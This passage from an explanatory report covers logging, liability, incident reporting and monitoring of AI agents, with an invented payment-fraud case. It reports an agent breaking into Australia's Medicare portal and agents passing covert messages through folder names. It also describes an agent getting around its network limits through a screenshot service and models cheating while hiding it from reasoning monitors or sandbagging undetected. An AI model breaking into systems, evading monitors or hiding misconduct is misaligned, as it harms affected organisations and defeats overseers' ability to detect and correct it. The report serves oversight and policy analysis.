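(The last two rows help to expose tampering.) The finance manager can get from the payment to the email in two steps. Without the row on the source of the bank details, she would have to search the day's 960 data changes, and she might not think to, because everything else about the payment looks normal.

All the systems should take their time from the same source. If the mail server's clock is a minute ahead of the agent's, an email that arrived before a change to the database can appear to have arrived after it, and 40 tool calls fall within that minute. The entry should identify the exact version of the model, because the provider may change the model behind a product name. It should also give the permissions as they stood at 10.20, since somebody may tighten them after the fraud.

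Zhao uses an invented case to illustrate the difficulty with approvals. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Zhao restates this as a claim that the authorization server has a grant for every external email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log includes a confirmation under a user's account in the agent's own chat window, but the server has no grant. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the restated claim. A useful approval field therefore identifies the person, what exactly they approved and which system recorded it, and that system should not be the agent.

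Subagents need their own log entries, which should identify the agent that created them. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a subagent, so the software has to record this when it happens. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of the actions an agent attempted and the errors it encountered. A log of only completed payments would not distinguish an agent that paid on its first attempt from one that paid after five blocked attempts.

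### Whether agents are easier to observe than people

The invented entry is more detailed than any record a company would normally have on a human clerk. Kolt suggests that AI agents' actions are, on some level, arguably more transparent than those of human agents. He notes that, besides having automatic records, developers know an agent's design and training data, can read its intermediate reasoning, and can run experiments on it that nobody could run on people. In one study he mentions, researchers built deceptive AI agents to test whether safeguards worked.

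Casey (2019) makes a related argument about vehicles and robots in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets courts infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident. Casey argues that a machine's own data can show who was at fault, so nobody has to find the faulty line of code. Many legal scholars had feared that nobody could prove fault in a machine with millions of lines of code. Casey's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started to change lanes, returned to its original lane and hit a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist, but he sued, accusing the car itself of negligent driving.

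A log of actions may not show why an agent took them. Sensors record speed, distance and position well, and a driver's fault often depends on these. But a payment by a retailer's agent would look the same in the log whether the agent had believed a forged email, misread a genuine one or followed a badly written instruction. Reasoning traces help, but they may not reflect what caused the action.

How much the agent's reason for acting matters depends on why someone wants to know it. If the log shows that the agent accepted new bank details from an email and that nothing in the system required a check, a court could find fault with the people who set it up without knowing what happened inside the model. Casey makes this point, and it applies to software agents too. But the software company needs to know the reason because it has to prevent the next fraud.

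If the log is good enough, a company can sometimes find out by experiment why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an agent changed bank details after reading an email that contained a suspicious sentence. The company can give the same model version the same inputs 100 times, then do another 100 runs without that sentence. If the agent changes the details in 90 of the runs with the sentence and in none without it, that is strong evidence that the sentence caused the change. The same test wouldn't work on a human clerk, who would remember the first run. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping settings and version details for this kind of reconstruction. The test also requires the complete prompt, and it becomes impossible once the model provider withdraws that version.

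The claim that agents are easier to observe is therefore true mainly for whoever holds the log and can run the model, which may not be the retailer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, adds in Stanford CIS's *What Happens When a Self-driving Car Is at Fault?* that people must be able to show that the data "should be believed", and that all sides must have the resources to analyse it.

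### Protecting the log

An agent should not be able to alter its own log. Even an agent with no intent to deceive might delete log files while clearing disk space, or follow an instruction in a malicious email to remove the evidence. The simplest protection is to have separate software write the log on a machine the agent can't access. The agent's requests pass through that software, which records each one before forwarding it.

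This keeps the agent out but not the people who run the machine, so many designs add a hash chain. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different result. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, entryₙ is the text of entry number n, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. In the retailer's case it would work like this:

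1. The logging software calculates a hash for each new entry from its text and the previous hash, and stores the result with the entry.
2. That evening, somebody at the software company edits entry 2,400 to remove the reference to the email.
3. An auditor recalculates the hashes and finds that the one for entry 2,400 no longer matches.
4. If the culprit replaces that hash too, entry 2,401 stops matching, because its hash depends on the old one. To hide the edit, the culprit has to recalculate every hash from entry 2,400 to entry 19,200, which is 16,801 of them.
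5. An ordinary laptop can do this in about a second. The edit is detectable only if somebody else already holds a later hash, such as the day's last one, because the new chain will end in a different value.

Step 5 matters most. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that authorises and logs agents' tool calls, and acknowledges that someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log undetected unless the latest hash is stored outside the system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about any log the operator controls, and proposes recording hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, while keeping the sensitive records off it. The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain. The software company could instead email the latest hash to the retailer and its accountant every hour. An edit made before the hash is sent would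 still go unnoticed, so the interval should be short.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an event was never logged. Auditors distinguish between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event is in the record. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, without going through the gateway. A log kept at the gateway could have had an intact hash chain and no record of that action.

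Zhao proposes comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass. For payments, the retailer already has its bank's records. For supplier details, the database can keep its own history of edits.

### How much to keep, and for how long

An entry like the one in the table, without the files it refers to, fits easily into 5 kilobytes (kB), or about 5,000 characters. For the whole agent this comes to

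19,200 × 5 kB = 96 MB a day.

Over six months this is about 17 GB if the agent works every day, or 12.5 GB over the 130 working days assumed earlier. The full prompts take up far more space. A language model usually keeps no memory between calls, so with each call the agent's software resends the standing instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. At 200 kB a call, the log grows by 3.84 GB a day and reaches about 700 GB in six months, or 500 GB on working days alone. Much of this is repetition, and the software can save space by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash. Without that saving, storing 700 GB would cost about $14 a month at two cents per gigabyte.

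Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave detail out of the log. Privacy is a stronger one, because the full prompts contain suppliers' emails, which include names, phone numbers and sometimes bank details or the reason someone was off sick. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation does not set a fixed period, so the retailer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

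Investigators would rather keep everything for a long time. Chan and colleagues note that some harms appear only after the agent has stopped running. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. In May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If the real supplier waited five weeks to ask for its money, a 30-day copy would already be gone, so the retailer or the software company has to keep its own logs.

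A sensible compromise is to keep the short entries for years and the full prompts for months. A year of short entries takes up about 25 GB, and they contain much less personal data than the prompts, though some remains. The hash of each email lets an auditor check later that a copy from the retailer's mail server is the one the agent read. Staff who need only the number of payments the agent made can see totals without opening any entry.

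Requests to delete personal data seem to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. The GDPR lets a company refuse such a request when it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation, but in other cases it may have to comply. Kodathala's design encrypts the sensitive contents and clears them on request but keeps the rows, so the hash chain stays intact. This can work if each link depends on a hash of the contents and not on the contents themselves. The software should also mix a random value into that hash and delete that value along with the contents. Otherwise, someone could recover a short item such as an account number by hashing every possibility until one matched.

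### Recognising a poor log

A log with a million entries can look impressive and still be poor if the entries lack the right fields. Zhao gives the example of an email whose log entry does not record a grant and lacks the reference number that would link it to other systems. The authorization server's log for that hour has also been lost in a storage migration. Nobody can show whether the email complied with the firm's policy, so Zhao classes it as undecidable. An auditor can judge a log by how many ordinary questions it leaves undecidable.

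The retailer can test the log before anything goes wrong. The finance manager picks a payment from the bank statement and asks the software company who instructed the agent, what it read, which permission applied and where the account number came from. If the answers take a week or depend on an engineer's memory, the log is poor. She should then trace a log entry to the bank's records and compare the day's totals. If the bank lists 97 payments and the log has 96, the agent or someone else has made a payment that bypassed the log.

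Gaps in the numbering of entries suggest that somebody has deleted some or that the software failed to write them. If the log contains no errors at all over several months, the software is probably not recording failed calls. Approvals that always arrive within a second of the request suggest that nobody is reading what they approve. Ezell and colleagues describe a gap that is harder to spot. When an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of screen images, which might not show that the agent or its user accepted a website's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

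## How the record reaches regulators, courts and people harmed

Even if the software company has kept everything the finance manager needs (the email, the change of account number and the payment at 10.20), she still has to ask for it. So do the bank, the supplier who never got its money, and any regulator who hears about the case. Most people with a stake in what an agent did cannot read its log, so the log does not narrow the information gap for them.

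### Who can see what

The model provider receives the agent's prompts and returns the model's replies, so it could find the forged email in a prompt. But it handles requests from many customers and does not know that this supplier would never change banks by email.

The software company, as system provider, holds the log and knows which instructions and permissions it shipped. But as Chan and colleagues note, it may have chosen not to store every input to protect its customers' privacy. The retailer, as deployer, knows its suppliers but sees only what the software company's screens show.

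The bank, which supplies the payment tool, sees only payment orders. But unlike the others, it may notice that the same account has started to receive money from several unrelated companies.

A regulator sees nothing until someone reports to it or it asks for information. For high-risk systems, Article 21 of the AI Act lets a national authority demand the logs that a provider controls, but the authority must give reasons for its request, so it must already have grounds for suspicion.

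The real supplier is in the worst position, because it knows that an invoice is unpaid but may not know that software handles the retailer's payments. If the supplier is a sole trader, the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the personal data the retailer holds about her, including the parts of the log that concern her. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. Neither right helps someone who doesn't suspect there is anything to ask about.

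In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that nobody can say who is responsible for it. Gardhouse and colleagues find the same problem in AI agents, because different companies develop the model, build the product and deploy it. The AI Act deals with this largely by making providers disclose information to the next company in the chain, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure doesn't adequately address such fragmented responsibility.

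The fraudulent payment supports them. The model acted on an email, the software company allowed emails to change bank details, the retailer let payments under €10,000 through without approval, and the bank accepted the order. Each party can truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss. Documents written before the sale cannot settle the matter, because the fault lies in a combination that did not exist until the retailer switched the agent on. Courts can deal with cars that contain parts from hundreds of suppliers because one manufacturer assembles and tests the finished car, whereas a deployer can connect an agent to a new tool at any time.

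Buyers learn little about an agent's safety from what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing for 23. A buyer cannot distinguish a company that tested its agent thoroughly but published nothing from one that did no testing.

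### Continuing access or occasional reports

Regulators usually learn about a product from documents filed before its sale, occasional inspections and accident reports. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Chan and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot account for the tools a customer later connects or the instructions the customer gives.

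Some harms also become visible only across many companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the final choice and judges how well the new staff perform. Bias in such an agent would be hard to spot within one company and might show only in hiring across many. Agents built on the same model can also share a weakness. If two hundred retailers each lost one payment to the same kind of email, each would have little to report, but someone who saw all two hundred losses would recognise a serious defect.

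Regulators may lack the capacity to use these records. In 2025 the European Commission said that its AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff, who also handled research, innovation and international policy. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models inside them. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division to slow intervention, and they doubt that governments can easily afford the expertise needed to oversee agents.

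No regulator could search the records of every AI company, because searching those of even one large developer takes a great deal of computing and money. In autumn 2026 OpenAI went back through about 50 petabytes of its own data to look for agents that had acted against their users' intentions. The search used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

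Officials can't read everything, so continuing visibility could mean that a regulator may draw a sample of logs at any time, that companies regularly file standard figures such as the number of blocked actions and reversed payments, and that a company must search its own records when the regulator asks a question. The regulator would still depend on the company to search honestly, but it could check some answers against the sample.

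### What companies must report, and how soon

Incident reports are the main route by which news of a failure reaches the state. The table compares three laws that set deadlines.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
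| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the Office of Emergency Services | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
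| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. A frontier model is one trained with a very large amount of computing power. California's duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

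The AI Act allows companies to submit an initial, incomplete report before they finish investigating. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authority, which gives both companies a reason to agree in advance on whom to call.

All three laws focus their reporting requirements on grave harm. In California, loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Companies mostly don't have to report near misses, and nothing in the table would require anyone to report the retailer's €8,640.

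### The Medicare portal

In 2026 the Australian government learned of a break-in by an AI agent almost three months after it happened. The case involved a website for statistics on spending under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

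On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

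OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while it was reviewing billions of past agent runs. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the discovery to a review of training incidents that followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face.

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later. Technicians confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

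Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected, but had since learned that it is better to inform them even with partial information. Information Age reported that he agreed the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said its staff had seen it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

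The email came 83 days after the break-in, by Canberra dates. Of those days, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the incident and 29 afterwards. A reporting deadline shortens only the later period, because it starts to run when the company finds out. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 26 days before the email, and the 15-day deadlines in California and the EU would have fallen on 27 August, 14 days before it.

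On the public facts, however, none of the three laws would have required a report. The agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing public suggests a catastrophic risk. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve this, because they usually put the duty on the organisation that lost the data, and Services Australia didn't know anyone had broken in.

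Monitoring would have done more than any deadline because it could have shortened the 54 days. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models live during training and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it is the best available indication of how much time live monitoring might save. The nine days after the email are a smaller problem, and a law that names the office to notify would be a simple remedy.

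### What Australia did next

Australia announced its response on 10 November. The official review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The review creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although The Express Tribune ran the headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

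Ministers went further than the recommendation and promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They plan to introduce legislation in 2027. If the law covers misaligned behaviour even when it injures no one, it would apply to a case like the Medicare portal, which the American and European triggers would not cover.

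The review also calls for ways to protect companies that report promptly, including those that report near misses. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and discovery leads to a penalty, the company is better off not looking. OpenAI did look, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world. But this protection shouldn't cover the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for it by reporting promptly.

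Another recommendation is that officials consider a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their model from causing harm. Enforcement also needs information. Federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian Computer Society also asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

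### Audits and evaluators inside the company

A company reports a problem only if it notices the problem and decides that it is reportable. Audits let an outsider look for problems that the company missed or chose not to report, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits of this kind. Chan and colleagues compare visibility into agents to the ways shareholders monitor managers, including financial audits. Annual audits still leave long gaps. An auditor who visited OpenAI every January would have found the Medicare break-in about half a year late, and only if it was in the sample.

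In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company and so have something closer to permanent access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators suit the Medicare case, because the agent was internal and no customer or regulator could have seen it. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that visibility should extend to agents that companies use only in-house, particularly at organisations that society depends on.

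These pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on terms that a company can set in its own favour. An evaluator needs access to the logs of training and testing runs as well as to finished models. The value of the pledges also depends on who pays the evaluator, who can dismiss them, and whether they may go to a regulator without the company's consent. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them. Without similar protection, an embedded evaluator is more like a consultant whom the company can dismiss.

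### The log as evidence

People harmed by an agent often need its records to prove their case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some of them. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, but their court procedures will still differ.

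The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't help the retailer, which is a company that has lost money. But consider a household that uses an agent to tidy its computer files, and the agent deletes fifteen years of family photographs. The claim would proceed like this:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Under Article 9, the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require a form that people can easily understand, which matters with a log of thousands of entries.
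2. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose. It also does so if the family shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. Even after disclosure, the case may be too technical for the family to prove without excessive difficulty. It then has to show only that a defect, or the link between the defect and the loss, is likely.
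4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good log may be its best means of doing so.

This gives a manufacturer a strong reason not to hide its log, but a weaker reason to keep it for long. The family has three years to sue after it learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and its rights usually last ten years from when the product went on sale. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months, and only for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that deleted the log in the seventh month could argue that it had nothing at its disposal to disclose. The family could answer that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. Until national courts decide, a careful manufacturer should keep at least the short entries for ten years.

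The directive mainly applies to manufacturers. It also covers a deployer that substantially modifies the product. Other deployers fall under national rules that usually require proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. The retailer has to rely on its contract with the software company, which may well limit how much it can claim.

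### Whether liability makes companies monitor

Kolt names visibility and liability among the principles that should govern AI agents. Economists' standard argument for liability is that a party that has to pay for a harm it could prevent will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it avoids. A regulator doesn't need to know which precautions those are, because the company knows its own agent better than any official does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

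The invented example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose that forged emails cost the retailer three payments of €8,640 a year. The software company could build in a rule that blocks payments to a changed account until somebody has telephoned the supplier, and this would prevent, on average, 2.5 of the three. Building and running it would cost €6,000 a year for this customer. The saving is

2.5 × €8,640 = €21,600 a year,

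so the rule is well worth having. But if the contract makes the software company bear only a quarter of such losses, its own saving is

0.25 × €21,600 = €5,400 a year,

which is less than the cost, so it doesn't build the rule. The retailer, which would save the other €16,200, should be glad to pay for it. To do that, it has to know that the agent accepts bank details from emails, and it finds this out only after the fraud.

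The Product Liability Directive reduces the problem of many hands for injured people by letting them claim the full amount from any liable company. The companies then settle among themselves who pays what. This protects the family that lost its photographs, but it doesn't ensure that the company best placed to prevent the next loss ends up paying.

Liability is also a weak incentive when a company may escape suit or when the harm exceeds what it can pay, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Both conditions can easily hold for agents. The Medicare break-in might have stayed unknown. A start-up with ten employees could sell an agent to thousands of businesses, cause losses far larger than its assets, and go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might require decent monitoring before offering cover, although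 it would need reliable records to set a price.

Compensation also comes after the harm. This is mostly acceptable for a wrong payment, because money can make up the loss, but it is a poor remedy for an injury or leaked medical records. Liability therefore works best where losses are moderate, somebody notices them and the record shows who caused them. Severe or hidden harms need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

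### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have good reasons not to publish logs. A log can contain standing instructions that a software company spent years refining and that a competitor could copy. Two laws limit who reads such secrets without letting the company withhold them from everybody. Under the Product Liability Directive, judges must consider trade secrets and may restrict who sees the evidence. California lets a developer black out trade secrets in the safety documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

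Security is a better reason for delay, because a detailed account of how the agent got into the Medicare portal would have helped attackers do the same until Services Australia fixed the flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. Whatever the exact figures, this risk is a reason to tell the affected organisation immediately and the public later, but it doesn't justify telling nobody for 29 days.

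Secrecy also makes official reassurances hard to check. The government released the review's recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the incident minor and said the agent had obtained no personal details. That may be right, but the public evidence for it comes largely from OpenAI's review of its own records, so an independent body should have examined the underlying log and published its finding, even if the log stayed secret.

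Privacy limits how much of an agent's log to pass on, because the log contains information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The retailer's supplier needs the entry that changed its bank details, the entry for the payment and the forged email. It doesn't need the other 19,198 entries from that day, which include other suppliers' prices, phone numbers and account details. A regulator investigating whether the agent generally accepts forged emails would need many more entries, but it wouldn't need most of the names.

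## Making sense of the record

At 17.00 the finance manager can have a complete log and still miss the fraud. Reading the day's 19,200 tool calls at three seconds each would take her 16 hours, and she has no particular reason to stop at entry 2,400, where the agent changed a supplier's bank details.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions can be hard to understand, for three reasons. There may be too much to read. Actions that are harmful together may look harmless individually. And it may be impossible to tell why the model acted as it did, because its internal workings are hard to interpret and its written reasoning may leave out the real cause. Searching and sorting the record helps a good deal with volume, less with spotting harmful combinations, and hardly at all with finding the model's reasons.

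### Actions that look harmless one at a time

The manager could check only the 96 payments. At three minutes each, this would take 4.8 hours, and the manager might well miss the fraud, because the fraudulent payment looks normal by itself. The warning sign is that it went into an account that had been changed twenty minutes earlier. A rule could list every payment to a supplier whose bank account had changed in the previous 30 days, and the list would be short because few suppliers change banks in a given month.

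Such a rule finds only the combinations that somebody thought of beforehand. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one that few people would have listed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation but could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory. The agents sent one another messages by creating folders there and using the folder names as the text. Each log entry showed an agent creating a folder, which its ordinary permissions allowed.

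OpenAI describes an even less obvious case in its technical report on the same incident. An agent without direct internet access put a small program inside a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The program fetched data from elsewhere and wrote it onto the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. Someone checking requests one by one would have seen an agent asking for a screenshot.

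### What a reasoning trace can prove

An agent's reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for its reasons, but it can omit them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent.

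The other study, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, concerned a model that cheated on programming tasks. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that read only the model's actions and final answers caught 60 per cent. However, when the researchers trained a model not to mention cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

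The results differ partly because the researchers tested different properties. Anthropic's researchers tested whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. OpenAI's tested whether it is monitorable, meaning that someone reading it can catch misconduct. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but it usually has to write out its reasoning to work out a complicated way of cheating. An unfaithful trace can therefore still be useful for catching misconduct, as long as it reveals the misconduct often enough.

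A faithful trace can also be useless as a warning. When the retailer's agent changed the bank details, it might have written "Hartley Packaging has sent a new account number, so I will update record 417." This could be an accurate record of the agent's reasoning and would alarm nobody, because the agent had not recognised the email as a forgery. The trace would still help later by suggesting that the forgery had fooled the agent, rather than that the agent had misread a genuine message.

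### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

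These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, which a retailer would not do. But some of the changes occur without such instructions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Astra was also less monitorable than earlier models in the company's standard tests, which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes.

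OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This evidence is weaker if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, because a model that reveals less would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI also reports that Astra took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests, and evidence about actions does not depend on how much the model reveals in its reasoning.

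Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring reasoning traces has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the model's calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra's reasoning harder to follow, but they worried that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

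An investigator should therefore treat a reasoning trace like witness testimony, which may be mistaken or incomplete. A trace that shows a plan to break a rule is strong evidence, but an investigator learns much less from a trace that shows no such plan, especially if it comes from a newer model.

### What automated monitors read, and when

Since nobody can read everything, companies use automated monitors, which range from simple rules to AI models that read an agent's whole history.

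| Monitor | What it reads | When it works | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields in the log, such as amount and account | Before, during or after the action | Violations somebody foresaw |
| AI reviewer | Tool calls, results and, if available, the reasoning trace | Before, during or after the action | Suspicious sequences, including some that nobody foresaw |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal activity | While the model is writing | Patterns that resemble known misconduct |
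| Later search | Stored logs | Days or months afterwards | Anything investigators have since learned to look for |

OpenAI combines several of these. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

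A deployer usually cannot copy all of this. An activation classifier needs access to the model's internals, which the retailer and the software company lack if they rent the model from a provider. OpenAI's categories also concern agents that do things their developers forbid. The retailer's agent was doing its job with permission but acting on false information, so a provider's monitor might not flag it. The retailer would need a monitor that accounts for how rarely suppliers change banks by email.

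OpenAI has published more about how much and how quickly it monitors than about how often its monitors are wrong. Before the summer of 2026, it mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their largest training runs. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all internal tool use, and in September to tool use by outside customers.

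OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, although this varies a good deal.

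The August post doesn't report how often the monitors raise false alarms or what share of bad actions they miss. Without these two figures, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how well the system works, even if it covers every agent. The closest thing to an accuracy result is OpenAI's claim that, in the Hugging Face attack, its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. That is encouraging, but the company made the assessment itself after studying the attack, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers already know.

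### Why most alerts are false

Error rates matter so much because bad actions are rare. Suppose the retailer's monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless calls, which sounds like a good result. Over a day this comes to

1% × 19,200 = 192 false alerts.

Reviewing 192 alerts at three minutes each takes 576 minutes, or 9.6 hours. The agent works for eight hours, so an alert arrives every two and a half minutes on average, and a single reviewer falls further behind all day.

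Now suppose the agent makes one bad call a day and the monitor catches it 90 per cent of the time. The monitor then produces 0.9 real alerts a day on average, so the total is 192.9, and

192.9 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 214.

About one alert in 214 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so reviewers may learn to stop reading them. The monitor would also miss about 13 bad calls over six months, or 130 working days.

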